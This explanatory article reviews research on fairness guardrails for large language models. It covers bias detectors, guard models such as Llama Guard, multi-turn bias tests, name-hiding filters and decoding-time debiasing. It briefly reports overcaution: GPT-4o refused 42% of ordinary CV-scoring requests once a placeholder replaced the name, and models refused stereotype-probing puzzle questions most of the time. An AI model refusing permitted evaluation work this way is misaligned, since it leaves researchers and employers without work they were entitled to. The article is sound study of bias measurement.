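# Fairness guardrails on the outputs of large language models

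## What does the 2024 survey ask of a fairness guardrail?

A guardrail is software that checks the inputs and outputs of a trained large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and may block, flag or change them. Guardrails commonly look for dangerous or abusive content, such as instructions for making a weapon. A fairness guardrail looks for social bias, which is stereotyping, demeaning or unequal treatment of people because of a group they belong to.

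An input guardrail checks a user's prompt before it reaches the model and can reject or alter it. An output guardrail checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. If the answer breaks a rule, the guardrail can withhold it, replace it with a stock warning, or send it back to the model for another attempt. Both guardrails operate at inference time, which is when a trained model produces an answer.

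If a model keeps describing nurses as women, its developer can rebalance the training text or adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Either change alters the model that produces every later answer, but it takes computing power and access to the parameters, which a company renting a closed model does not have. A guardrail doesn't need that access. It leaves the bias in the model and is meant to keep it from reaching the user, so it has to detect the problem afresh in each answer.

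*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known guard model from Meta, a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The team further trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of 13,997 labelled examples. Llama Guard receives a numbered list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's side or the assistant's. It judges one conversation at a time, writing "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the numbers of the violated categories. In the team's illustration, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo, so the question is safe but the answer is unsafe, under "Criminal Planning".

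### The survey and its journal version

*Safeguarding Large Language Models*, a June 2024 preprint by Dong, Mu and colleagues, reviews what guardrails of this kind should enforce. The survey, led from the University of Liverpool, covers eight properties, including privacy, toxicity, hallucination (invented or irrelevant answers) and fairness. The group warns that such requirements can conflict.

*Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence Review* in October 2025. Its fairness section is the same as in the 2024 version except for the citation style, so it is not a 2025 review of fairness research. Both versions quote the Oxford English Dictionary as defining fairness as "imperfect and just treatment", where "imperfect" must be a slip for "impartial". For the journal version, Dong, Mu and colleagues added a subsection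 in which they concede that the field has no standard benchmark for guardrails.

### What the fairness section covers

The section's main example is about GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. When asked who is likely to be a CEO, the model might answer "He is likely to be a CEO", and when asked about a secretary, it might answer with "she". Dong and colleagues say this pattern may occur but don't report how often. The example is well chosen because neither answer contains a slur or an insult. A strict reader could object to either answer alone, since the question didn't mention gender, but most of the harm comes from repeatedly pairing high-status work with men and supporting work with women over many answers.

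The section then turns to debiasing, meaning any step that aims to reduce social bias in a model's output, and divides the research into two kinds. Intrinsic debiasing acts on the model's internal representations of language before anyone applies the model to a particular task. One common technique, counterfactual data augmentation, uses a list of word pairs to swap terms such as "he" and "she" in the training text, so that both groups appear in the same contexts. Another project retrained RoBERTa, an older language model, on 98,000 pairs of original and altered passages. A third method adds a module after the model's text encoder to filter bias out of the encoding.

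Extrinsic debiasing tries to make a model's outputs on a particular task consistent across groups. The survey's examples also change the model itself. One method, DAMA, uses causal analysis to find the layers most prone to gender bias and intervenes there. Other researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further on selected data), in one case with material relevant to particular cultures. Dong and colleagues note that few organisations can afford that last approach.

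Only then does the section reach methods that leave the parameters alone. There are four:

- Huang and colleagues used specially designed templates to reduce bias in code that a model writes.
- Tao and colleagues tried "cultural prompting", which reduced cultural bias overall but did nothing, or made matters worse, for some countries.
- Oba and colleagues put short text preambles, built from hand-written templates, before the user's request to suppress gender bias.
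- Dwivedi and colleagues combined careful prompt wording with in-context examples, sample answers placed in the prompt for the model to imitate.

Besides these four, about eight techniques change the training data, the parameters or the architecture. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), the same group's position paper from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows a similar balance. It sorts fairness methods into six works that modify the model and four that engineer its inputs and outputs.

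Most of the survey's fairness section covers things that are not guardrails. Dong and colleagues define a guardrail as an algorithm that examines inputs or outputs and decides whether to take some enforcement action. The four exceptions also need a qualification, because a preamble or a set of examples steers the model beforehand without examining anything. Whether that steering works is a separate question from whether software can catch a biased answer. The section cites no study of a filter that reads a finished answer and stops it for being unfair.

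### What a tick in the table means

The survey also has a table that matches six software tools against the eight properties. Llama Guard, Guardrails AI and TruLens have ticks for fairness, while NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and two tools for constraining a model's output, Guidance AI and LMQL, have dashes. Dong and colleagues don't give a criterion for the ticks or report any tests to support them. The tools' documentation gives some idea of what the ticks could refer to.

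Llama Guard has no fairness category. The closest of its six categories is "Violence & Hate", which covers slurs, hateful sentiments and statements that advocate discrimination on grounds such as race, gender or disability. An answer that assumes the secretary is a woman contains none of these. But an operator can rewrite the list of categories without retraining the guard model, and Inan and colleagues report success with new policies supplied this way. The tick may therefore mean that someone could build a fairness guardrail with Llama Guard.

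Guardrails AI is a framework that wraps a model and runs "validators" on its output. When a check fails, the framework can prompt the model to try again. One validator, *Bias Check*, dates from March 2024. Its documented purpose is to "ensure fairness of model output across various demographic groups". In its usage example, "The movie was great." passes and "Why do men think that movie was great?" fails. But the validator receives only one piece of text at a time, so it cannot compare outputs across groups.

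TruLens is an odder case because it has a fairness tick in a table of guardrails but does not block anything. According to the documentation page TruLens' *LLM Provider*, its "stereotypes" function uses a language model to score a prompt and response between 0 and 1 for whether the response adds a stereotype that the prompt did not contain. That is closer to social bias than anything in Llama Guard's default list. But TruLens is a toolkit for evaluation, and Dong and colleagues themselves write that it is not designed to constrain inputs and outputs.

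The survey's dash for NeMo is also inconclusive. NVIDIA advertises built-in support for Llama Guard, which has a tick, so an operator can run Llama Guard inside NeMo. NeMo does seem to lack a dedicated fairness check of its own. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* introduces its ready-made guardrails under content safety, jailbreak detection, topic control, personal data, agent security and third-party services, without mentioning bias.

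Product names don't help much either. OPEA's *Bias Detection Microservice*, a component from an open-source project for business AI systems, uses the sentence "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician" as its example and scores it 0.74 for bias on a scale from 0 to 1. The sentence is slanted political writing, which has little to do with treating one social group worse than another.

A tick in the fairness row is evidence that a tool has, or can host, some check related to bias, but it doesn't indicate how much bias the check catches or how many harmless texts it flags.

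### What the authors recommend

Dong and colleagues want developers to filter and diversify training data, and to adjust parameters so that the model does not rely too heavily on certain patterns. They also want developers to add bias detectors that scan the model's outputs and flag suspect ones for people to review and correct. Developers should also keep updating the model with new data and feedback as social norms shift.

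Of these, only the detector is a guardrail in the group's own sense, and the passage names no detector and cites no trial of one. Commercial detectors do exist, such as *Bias Detection* from the data and AI software company Dataiku. It passes text through a small specialised model and can then use a larger language model to confirm the result. When it finds bias, the operator can have it block the request, log the exchange for auditing, or instruct the model to rewrite its answer. Logging is the closest of the three to the human review that Dong and colleagues have in mind.

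Dong and colleagues' last recommendation is short but shapes the problem more than the others. They expect that once people have settled on definitions, the definition of fairness will be "distribution-based rather than point-based". The same sentence appeared in their earlier position paper, which contrasts fairness with "unintended responses" such as hate speech. A point-based measure judges each output alone. That suits hate speech, because a hateful sentence is hateful whatever the model wrote to anyone else. A distribution-based measure compares many outputs across groups. Dong and colleagues give no example, so here is an invented one.

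### Sixty percent and forty-eight percent

An employer uses an LLM to read CVs and recommend people for interview. The model recommends 60% of one group of applicants and 48% of another, though the two groups have similar qualifications. Every rejection comes with a polite, plausible reason, such as too little experience with budgets or a gap in technical training. A recruiter who read any single rejection would find nothing to object to.

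The fewer people applied, the more easily chance could explain the 12-point gap. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies by chance, is the square root of 0.60 × 0.40/n + 0.48 × 0.52/n, where n is the number of applicants in each group. With 100 applicants in each group, the standard error is about 7 points, so the gap is about 1.7 standard errors. If the model treated the groups alike, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur roughly one time in eleven. With 1,000 in each group, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and the gap is about 5.4 standard errors, which would occur by chance less than once in ten million trials.

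Dong and colleagues refer to estimating "posterior distributions" and measuring the distance between them. For a yes-or-no recommendation, a posterior distribution describes how likely each possible value of a group's true recommendation rate is, given the data. After seeing 100 applicants from each group, an analyst who began with no view about either rate would put the probability that the first group's rate is higher at about 96%. The distance between the two groups' observed distributions of recommendations is the gap between their recommendation rates, 0.12.

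*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition of group fairness. For a chosen statistic M, such as the recommendation rate, and a tolerance ε, the system is fair if |M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε for every pair of groups G and G′. The CV screener fails with a tolerance of 5 points but passes with 15. The mathematics doesn't determine which tolerance is right, and Gallegos and colleagues write that there is "no universal fairness specification". For free text, the analyst must first turn each answer into a number, for instance with a program that scores its sentiment.

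A filter that reads one answer at a time cannot detect the gap, because the gap appears only across many answers. A guardrail would have to record past recommendations, know or infer each applicant's group, and wait for enough applicants. A gap of 12 points needs around 136 applicants per group to reach two standard errors, and a gap of 3 points (60% against 57%) needs more than 2,000. Even after detecting a gap, the guardrail would have no obvious answer to block, because the statistics indicate that the screener favours one group overall but do not identify which rejected applicants should have had an interview.

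### Counterfactual pairs

The other common measure, which compares a model's outputs for a counterfactual pair, requires less waiting. A counterfactual pair is two inputs that are identical except for the group they name or imply, such as the same CV under a man's name and under a woman's. If the model recommends one and rejects the other, qualifications cannot explain the difference. Gallegos and colleagues call the underlying standard invariance, meaning that the outputs for the two versions should be the same by whatever metric the tester has chosen.

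Pairing also makes a gap easier to detect in a small sample. If the model reads 100 CVs, each in two versions, and recommends 45 in both versions, 15 only in the first and 3 only in the second, the rates are again 60% and 48%. But the gap is about 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.7, because differences between applicants no longer add noise. A single mismatched pair is weaker evidence, since many models vary their answers from one run to the next.

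A screener can pass this name-swap test and still fail the comparison of groups, because the rest of the CV stays the same and may include a postcode or school that correlates with group membership. Gallegos and colleagues class unequal treatment through such proxies as indirect discrimination. A screener can also fail the test but pass the group comparison, if it favours men on some CVs and women on others and the overall rates are equal. A guardrail has only the model's answer to the real CV, so to apply the test it must change the name and run the model again.

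## Can a guardrail recognise a biased output?

Dong and colleagues recommended bias detectors in 2024 without citing a trial of one. For a broad trial, *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assembled 46,781 English texts from twelve existing datasets. Some of the texts are hate speech or other toxic writing, some express a stereotype, and some link a gender to an occupation. About 70% are biased. Many of the others mention the same groups harmlessly, so a detector can't succeed just by spotting a group's name.

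Each biased text is labelled with the characteristics it targets, from a list of nine: gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race or ethnicity, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. Roughly 12% of the biased texts target more than one.

The team built some detectors by prompting general-purpose models of 8 to 72 billion parameters with a written policy on bias and up to ten labelled examples. A search program picked the examples for their similarity to the text under review. The team built other detectors by fine-tuning smaller models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, on about half of the collection. They also gave the same policy and examples to Llama Guard 3, a successor to the guard model that Inan and colleagues described.

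### Hate speech and stereotypes

The main score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged texts that are biased) with recall R (the share of biased texts that the detector flags). The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), usually multiplied by 100, so a detector that flags no biased texts scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

When most texts are biased, a detector can get a high F1 score even if it flags too many unbiased ones. In a collection that is 70% biased, a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 70% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 82. Llama Guard 3 scored 75 overall. GLM-4, a nine-billion-parameter model, scored 87 but flagged 78% of the unbiased texts. It therefore helps to look separately at the false positive rate, which is the share of unbiased texts that a detector flags, and the false negative rate, which is the share of biased texts that it misses.

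The table shows results from Majumdar and colleagues for Llama Guard 3 and the general-purpose model Llama-3.1-70B, each given ten examples, and for the best fine-tuned classifier, DeBERTa-v2-XL.

| | Llama Guard 3 | Llama-3.1-70B | DeBERTa-v2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on HateXplain (hate speech) | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| F1 on ToxiGen (machine-written toxic text) | 84 | 82 | 83 |
| F1 on StereoSet (stereotypes) | 36 | 76 | 77 |
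| F1 on BBQ (stereotypes) | 17 | 74 | 95 |
| F1 on BEC-Pro (gender and occupations) | 0 | 92 | 100 |
| False positive rate, all texts | 18.6% | 55.7% | 22.5% |
| False negative rate, all texts | 35.9% | 4.6% | 4.7% |

Llama Guard 3 detects hate about as well as the other two but misses most stereotypes. One StereoSet text describes a Hispanic professor who came to the country illegally, and the unbiased version describes the same professor as a legal citizen. Neither contains a hostile word, so a detector has to recognise the stereotype to distinguish them.

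This is a harsh test for Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to moderate conversations with AI systems. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that guard models are not designed to find bias in raw text. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one BBQ item, a Muslim man goes to a party to pick up drunk girls while his Sikh friend keeps people safe, and the text concludes that the Muslim man probably harassed a woman. The conclusion follows from the story, but the item is labelled biased because the story as a whole repeats a stereotype. Failing to flag it would be an understandable mistake for a guard model.

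Llama-3.1-70B misses very few biased texts but flags more than half of the unbiased ones. DeBERTa misses about as few biased texts and flags far fewer unbiased ones. It takes around 100 milliseconds per text, compared with nearly 600 for Llama-3.1-70B.

### Uneven errors

A detector can perform well on average but poorly for some groups. Llama Guard 3's false negative rate was 76 percentage points higher for the worst-detected characteristic than for the best-detected one. The gap was 27 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 21 for DeBERTa. Detection was weakest for nationality and physical appearance.

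A shortage of training examples explains only part of this. Physical appearance is the rarest target in the collection, but socioeconomic status is also uncommon and the fine-tuned models did best on it. Some of the nationality errors may come from the labelling scheme, which classes bias against Mexicans as nationality bias but bias against Hispanics as racial bias. A detector that chose race instead of nationality would be counted as missing the nationality bias, but a guardrail built on it would still flag the text.

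The DeBERTa version in the table was trained with extra weight on rarer targets. Without the weighting, its gap between characteristics was 31 points instead of 21, but its false positive rate was slightly lower, at 20.3%.

Texts that target two groups at once are even harder for the small classifiers. DeBERTa's false negative rate on texts aimed at both gender and race differed by 31 points from its rate on texts aimed at only one of them. For gender and sexual orientation, the difference was 28 points. Llama-3.1-70B had smaller gaps, of 9 and 16 points respectively. DeBERTa raised fewer false alarms than Llama-3.1-70B but was less reliable for people who face both kinds of prejudice.

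### What 2,205 false alarms look like

Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 answers in a day and 200 of them, or 2%, are biased. A guardrail with DeBERTa's error rates would catch about 191 of the biased answers (200 × 0.953) and miss about 9. It would also flag 2,205 unbiased answers (9,800 × 0.225), so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. A person reviewing the flagged answers would read more than eleven unbiased ones for every biased one. If the guardrail blocked flagged answers automatically, it would withhold over a fifth of the chatbot's unbiased answers.

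The same classifier looks much better on the benchmark because most of the texts there are biased. If 70% of texts are biased, about 91% of its flags would be right. For even half of its flags to be right when 2% of texts are biased, its false positive rate would have to fall from 22.5% to just under 2%.

The 2% figure is invented, and ordinary answers may well be easier to recognise as unbiased than the benchmark's unbiased texts. The benchmark includes awkward cases, such as a Reddit user complaining that people take every black person for a criminal. A detector would rarely mistake a chatbot's advice on a spreadsheet formula for bias. Even if such answers lowered the false positive rate to 5%, the guardrail would still raise 490 false alarms, and about 28% of its flags would be correct.

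### Unfamiliar text

DeBERTa was trained and tested on different texts from the same twelve datasets. Each dataset has its own style and labelling rules, and a classifier can learn those instead of learning to recognise bias. *BiasGuard* (Fan, Chen and Liu, 2025) reports that a classifier trained on ToxiGen was right about 90% of the time on that dataset but only 41% to 60% of the time on four others. DeBERTa's training was more varied, so its accuracy might not fall as far, but only a test on a dataset outside the twelve would show this.

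Fan and colleagues also built a detector, BiasGuard, by training a 14-billion-parameter model to work through written rules about bias before judging a text. It was right on 73% and 79% of texts from the two datasets that supplied its training examples, and on 71% to 81% of texts from three other datasets. Its accuracy is hardly lower on unfamiliar text, but an error on every fourth or fifth text is a lot for software that blocks answers.

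Much of BiasGuard's benefit seems to come from its written rules. Fan and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as an LLM judge (a language model used to label other text). With a plain instruction, its accuracy was between 54% and 67%, depending on the dataset. With the rules in its prompt, it reached 68% to 81%, about the same as BiasGuard. On one dataset of offensive posts, the rules cut the rate of wrongly flagged texts from 40% to 6%. An operator could add rules to a prompt with little effort, but someone would first have to write down what counts as bias.

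### Bias over a conversation

These tests use isolated pieces of text, while people usually talk to a chatbot over several turns. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, mostly small ones that anyone can download, in multi-turn conversations. Each conversation started from one of 240 stereotypes about age, appearance, disability, gender, race or religion, such as "Women are emotional". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user. It wrote an opening question related to the stereotype, then based each follow-up question on the dialogue so far. Its instructions ruled out slurs and open statements of the stereotype. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether each answer was biased.

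When asked about each stereotype in a single question, the models gave biased answers 1.7% to 12.9% of the time, depending on the model. Over five turns, 9.2% to 16.3% of dialogues contained at least one biased answer when the questioner was prompted to ask neutral questions, and 15.0% to 25.8% did when it was prompted to draw out bias indirectly. In another 8% to 11% of all dialogues, bias first appeared in turns six to ten.

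These totals don't show that models become more biased as a conversation goes on, because five answers give a model five chances to produce a biased one. Three of the six models gave biased answers to 4.2% of the single questions, and at that rate five independent answers would include at least one biased answer about 19% of the time. Their five-turn results ranged from 9% to 26%. Hida and colleagues also found no steady rise in bias from turn to turn, and a model that gave a biased answer often went back to unbiased ones. A guardrail therefore has to check every answer, since unbiased early answers are weak evidence that later ones will be unbiased.

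The team then ran the finished dialogues through ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google that gives a text a harm score between 0 and 1. If either the question or the answer in a turn scored at least 0.5, they counted that turn and every later one as blocked. They compared the results with those for FairMT-Bench, an older test with pre-written user messages, some of which push openly for a stereotype. ShieldGemma blocked most of the FairMT-Bench dialogues by the fifth turn. It blocked far fewer of the new, politer dialogues, and some of those it let through contained biased answers. ShieldGemma's success on the older test seems to have depended heavily on that test's crude wording.

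### How reliable is an LLM judge?

All the conversation figures depend on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. To check them, three of the study's authors labelled 125 answers from 25 dialogues without seeing the verdicts. Their majority label matched GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 79% of the answers.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most answers were unbiased and two labellers who usually write "no" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. The kappa here was 0.31, which implies that chance alone would produce about 70% agreement. Hida and colleagues prefer a related measure, Gwet's AC1, because kappa can be unreliable when one label is much more common than the other. AC1 uses a lower estimate of chance agreement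 and was 0.70. Both measures describe the same 125 answers, so anyone who quotes the AC1 should probably quote the kappa as well.

The human labellers agreed with one another only 74% of the time. In one dialogue, the user asks whether society often overlooks people who don't fit beauty standards, and the model replies that it does and blames narrow ideals. GPT-4o-mini and two of the three humans labelled this reply biased. The reply describes a prejudice without rejecting the belief behind it. Reasonable people can disagree about whether that counts as bias, and a better judge model would not remove this kind of disagreement.

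The labellers later reviewed the answers on which they had disagreed with GPT-4o-mini, this time with its explanations, and agreement rose to 97%. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini judges accurately, because people can find a fluent explanation convincing even when it is wrong.

### Newer guard models

Some newer guard models include social bias among the risks they screen for. *Granite Guardian* (2024), IBM's paper on one such model, lists it alongside profanity, violence and unethical behaviour. *CoBia* (2025), a study of bias in constructed conversations, used Granite Guardian as one of three automatic judges. Neither fact shows how often the model is right about stereotypes.

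The most direct check from 2026 comes from *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models*, a study of compressed models. A graduate student labelled 400 answers to bias-probing prompts without seeing Llama Guard 3's results, and judged 31% of them biased. About 70% of Llama Guard 3's flags were right, but only 50% were right where the models had continued a text about a stereotype. The overall figures imply that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged roughly 13% of the unbiased answers and missed about a third of the biased ones. At those error rates, if only 2% of answers were biased, about 9% of its flags would be right. The error rates are close to those Majumdar and colleagues found on raw text, which suggests that their test was less unfair to Llama Guard 3 than it might seem.

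The same study tried Qwen3Guard, a newer guard model from Alibaba. Its flags were right more often than Llama Guard 3's, but it did not do better on every measure. Hida and colleagues also ran Qwen3Guard on their dialogues. Under the indirect questioning, it flagged Google's Gemma3-12B less than any other model, although GPT-4o-mini had judged Gemma3-12B the second most biased of the six. This may be because Qwen3Guard's categories don't match Hida and colleagues' definition of bias.

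Reward models, which score answers during training so that a language model learns to produce better ones, have a similar weakness. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) breaks down the accuracy of five reward models by type of harm, and four were least accurate on discrimination. The 2026 evidence is still thin. It suggests that at least one newer guard model raises fewer false alarms, but does not show that any of the newer models can reliably recognise a stereotype.

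### Stereotypes that appear only in reasoning

Jahara, Dredze and Levy (2025), in *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles*, wrote 6,048 puzzles in which a model must work out from clues who has which job, hobby or pet. The puzzles come in sets of three with the same logical structure. In one version, the solution fits gender stereotypes (for example, Alice is a nurse and Ben is a doctor). Another version reverses the stereotypes, and a third replaces the names with neutral labels such as "Person A". The clues contain everything the model needs to solve each puzzle, so stereotypes don't help.

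The models solved the most puzzles when the solution matched the stereotype. On the smallest puzzles, which involved two people, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B solved 67% of the stereotypical versions, 56% of the neutral ones and 41% of the reversed ones. Every model tested showed a gap in the same direction at every puzzle size. But when Jahara and colleagues asked two of the models openly stereotyped questions, such as whether the man or the woman was eating the steak, the models refused 62% to 96% of the time. Their safety training had done more to make them avoid the subject than to make them reason without the stereotype.

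An answer that wrongly makes Ben the doctor looks like an ordinary mistake in a puzzle. The team gave Llama Guard 4, Meta's newer guard model, the larger puzzles with Llama-3.1-70B's solutions and explicitly instructed it to look for implicit bias. It raised nine flags in just over 6,000 checks, all on puzzles about health conditions and all classed as defamation. Many of the solutions gave no reason for a flag, so a low count is partly correct. But as with the CV screener, the bias is a difference between success rates, which a check of a single output cannot measure.

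Changing how the model worked had more effect than inspecting its output. When Jahara and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B to reason step by step, the average gap between stereotypical and reversed puzzles shrank by 56%. Telling it to be unbiased gave mixed results and widened the gap on some of the larger puzzles. The models date from 2024, and many newer ones reason step by step without being told to, so their gaps may be smaller.

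## Can bias be reduced at the output without retraining the model?

The easiest way to change a model's answers is to add an instruction to its prompt. This seems to work in simple hiring tests. When a model reads the same CV under different names, an instruction to ignore race and gender brings the gap in interview rates close to zero. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reproduced that result and then made the task more like real recruitment.

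Karvonen and Marks varied only the details that signalled whether a candidate was Black or White, male or female. They also tried four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In the simple version of the test, four open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The largest gap in the study, averaged over the four instructions, was about 12 points.

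The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Meta's careers page includes phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained this, but the gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases.

Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering made the racial gap disappear. The gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who tested the prompt without that instruction would have thought the problem was solved.

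A guardrail that checks the models' written reasoning would not catch this bias either. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in these justifications. Karvonen and Marks also looked closely at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's implied group, and its reasoning never mentioned the group.

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tried two prompt changes on older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. One asked the model to give reasons, and the other told it to uphold company values of diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither reliably reduced bias, and asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. The models tended to hire women more often than men with the same CV, but most of them offered women less pay. An instruction that pushed a model to favour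 women would therefore narrow the pay gap but widen the hiring gap.

### Hiding the name

An input filter can remove information that a prompt would only instruct the model to ignore. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in Japanese. Five models scored 60 CVs from 1 to 10, with each CV shown under twelve male and twelve female names. On average, a CV scored 0.16 points higher under a female name.

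Hoffstedde and colleagues instructed the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. The instruction reduced the difference by an estimated 0.02 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.07 points to an increase of 0.02, so even at the favourable end the instruction removed less than half of the bias. They tested only one wording, and another might work better.

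The input filter was OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which finds personal details in a text and replaces them with placeholders. It caught every name. In the analysis of the filter, female names had an advantage of 0.139 points, and hiding the name removed 0.135 of those points. A large reduction was expected, because the two versions of each CV differed only in the name and became identical once the filter hid it. Any remaining difference was noise. About 17% of these identical pairs received different scores, even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

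The experiment shows that the filter can find Japanese names reliably, but real CVs contain other clues to a candidate's race or ethnicity. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised CVs, the open-weight models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over candidates from the predominantly White Georgetown and Emory.

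The filter also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name, so Hoffstedde and colleagues could evaluate the filter on only the other four models.

### Choosing between continuations

Other methods act while the model is writing. *BiasFilter* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a model write several versions of an answer and keeps the ones that a second model scores as fairest. It works with closed commercial models as well as open ones.

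In one BiasFilter example, the model has to continue a text that begins by complaining that eighteen-year-old parents are too immature. In the first round, the model writes up to eight continuations of 128 tokens each. Tokens are words or pieces of words, so each continuation is roughly 100 words long. One might call teenage parents reckless, while another might point out that maturity doesn't depend only on age. A fairness reward model scores all the continuations, and BiasFilter keeps the best four. In the next round, the model extends those four into a new set of up to eight. After four rounds, the text reaches its limit of 512 tokens, and BiasFilter returns the version with the highest score. The model writes up to eight times as much text as the user sees.

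The reward comes from comparing two copies of a small language model, the original and one trained to prefer less biased answers. The score of a partial answer is the sum of wₖ log(π(yₖ)/π₀(yₖ)) over its tokens, where yₖ is the k-th token, π(yₖ) is the probability the trained copy gives it, and π₀(yₖ) is the probability the original gives it. A token that training made more likely raises the score. The weight wₖ is about 1/k, so the 100th token counts one-tenth as much as the 10th, and a stereotype near the end of a long answer affects the score less than one near the start.

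The table gives results for Llama-3-8B before and after filtering. The bias score runs from 0 to 99, and lower is better. Regard measures how favourably a text portrays a group, and higher is better.

| | Bias score, continuations | Regard, continuations | Bias score, conversation | Regard, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18.0 → 10.8 | 0.41 → 0.47 | 19.4 → 19.1 | 0.29 → 0.31 |
| Gender | 15.8 → 9.3 | 0.39 → 0.41 | 12.0 → 9.8 | 0.25 → 0.29 |
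| Race | 18.3 → 12.4 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 20.4 → 17.1 | 0.24 → 0.31 |
| Religion | 14.0 → 9.4 | 0.41 → 0.48 | 16.4 → 12.8 | 0.29 → 0.36 |

The improvement is much larger for continuations than for conversation, where the score for age barely changed. On Mistral-7B, however, that score fell from 15.7 to 13.7, so the method can work in conversation too.

GPT-4 assigned the bias scores using instructions that reserve 0 to 39 for neutral text free of prejudice. Every average in the table was already in that range before BiasFilter was applied. A few of the unfiltered outputs could still have been very biased, but most were probably mild.

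GPT-4 also rated the 30,000 answers from which the training examples were drawn. Cheng and colleagues paired the answers it rated most and least biased for each prompt, and had people check the pairs they kept. The reward model therefore learned largely to reproduce GPT-4's ratings of bias, and GPT-4 then graded the result. If GPT-4 rates bias oddly, the system could score well by matching those ratings.

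Regard is a useful check here because it comes from a separate classifier. It rose in seven of the eight comparisons, which suggests that the changes don't only reflect how GPT-4 judges bias. The exception was race in continuations, where regard fell slightly although GPT-4's bias score improved by a third. But regard measures how favourably groups are portrayed, not whether they are treated equally. If a model became more flattering about everyone, its regard score would rise even if it still flattered one group more than another.

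BiasFilter can choose only among the answers that the model writes, so if all eight candidates are biased, it still returns the best-scoring one. On the part of FairMT-Bench that asks for answers in a fixed format, BiasFilter lowered the share of GPT-4o's dialogues judged biased from 93% to 82%, but the share for Llama-2-7B stayed at 88.5%.

### Correcting one word at a time

Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, makes the same kind of choice for each word. In one prompt, the model has to continue a story in which a new lead surgeon walks into an operating room and the nurses look to someone. Raheem tried three methods.

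In best-of-N, the model proposes several next words and a judge model picks the one with the best combined score for fairness and fluency. In critique and revision, the model proposes one word. If the judge scores the word's fairness below 0.8 out of 1, the judge writes a specific criticism, for example that the word implies surgeons are men, and the model tries again. In self-audit, the model checks its own word against eight written principles and revises it if it finds a violation.

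Raheem first tested these methods on sentences with one missing word. In English, GPT-4o-mini's average fairness score was 0.52 without correction, 0.57 with best-of-N, 0.76 with self-audit and 0.92 with critique and revision. On Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, critique and revision also reached 0.92, but best-of-N lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.52. Raheem's explanation is that small models tend to propose nearly the same word every time, which leaves the judge little to choose from.

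The models then wrote 20 words in response to each of ten prompts. GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 with either critique-and-revision or self-audit. The smaller models lost much of their fluency, and Llama's fluency score fell as low as 0.14 under best-of-N.

GPT-4o-mini is the judge that both selects the words and gives the final scores. In critique and revision, the model revises each word until GPT-4o-mini scores it at least 0.8 or the attempts run out, so a high average from GPT-4o-mini is almost guaranteed. Self-audit also used GPT-4o-mini's scores to decide whether to accept a revision, although Raheem presents it as an alternative that needs no judge. The 20-word test is a little more independent because the judge graded each passage as a whole. Raheem acknowledges the problem, and no people rated the outputs.

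On the surgeon prompt, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave a fairness score of 0.30 to a continuation beginning "him for guidance" and 1.00 to one beginning "her for guidance". A model that always made the surgeon a woman would get a perfect score on this prompt, although it would be as lopsided as one that always made the surgeon a man.

### When a gate saves work

Most words carry no stereotype, so correcting every word wastes effort. Raheem added a gate that prompts the writing model with a quick yes-or-no question about whether the proposed word could reinforce a stereotype in its context. The correction runs only if the answer is yes.

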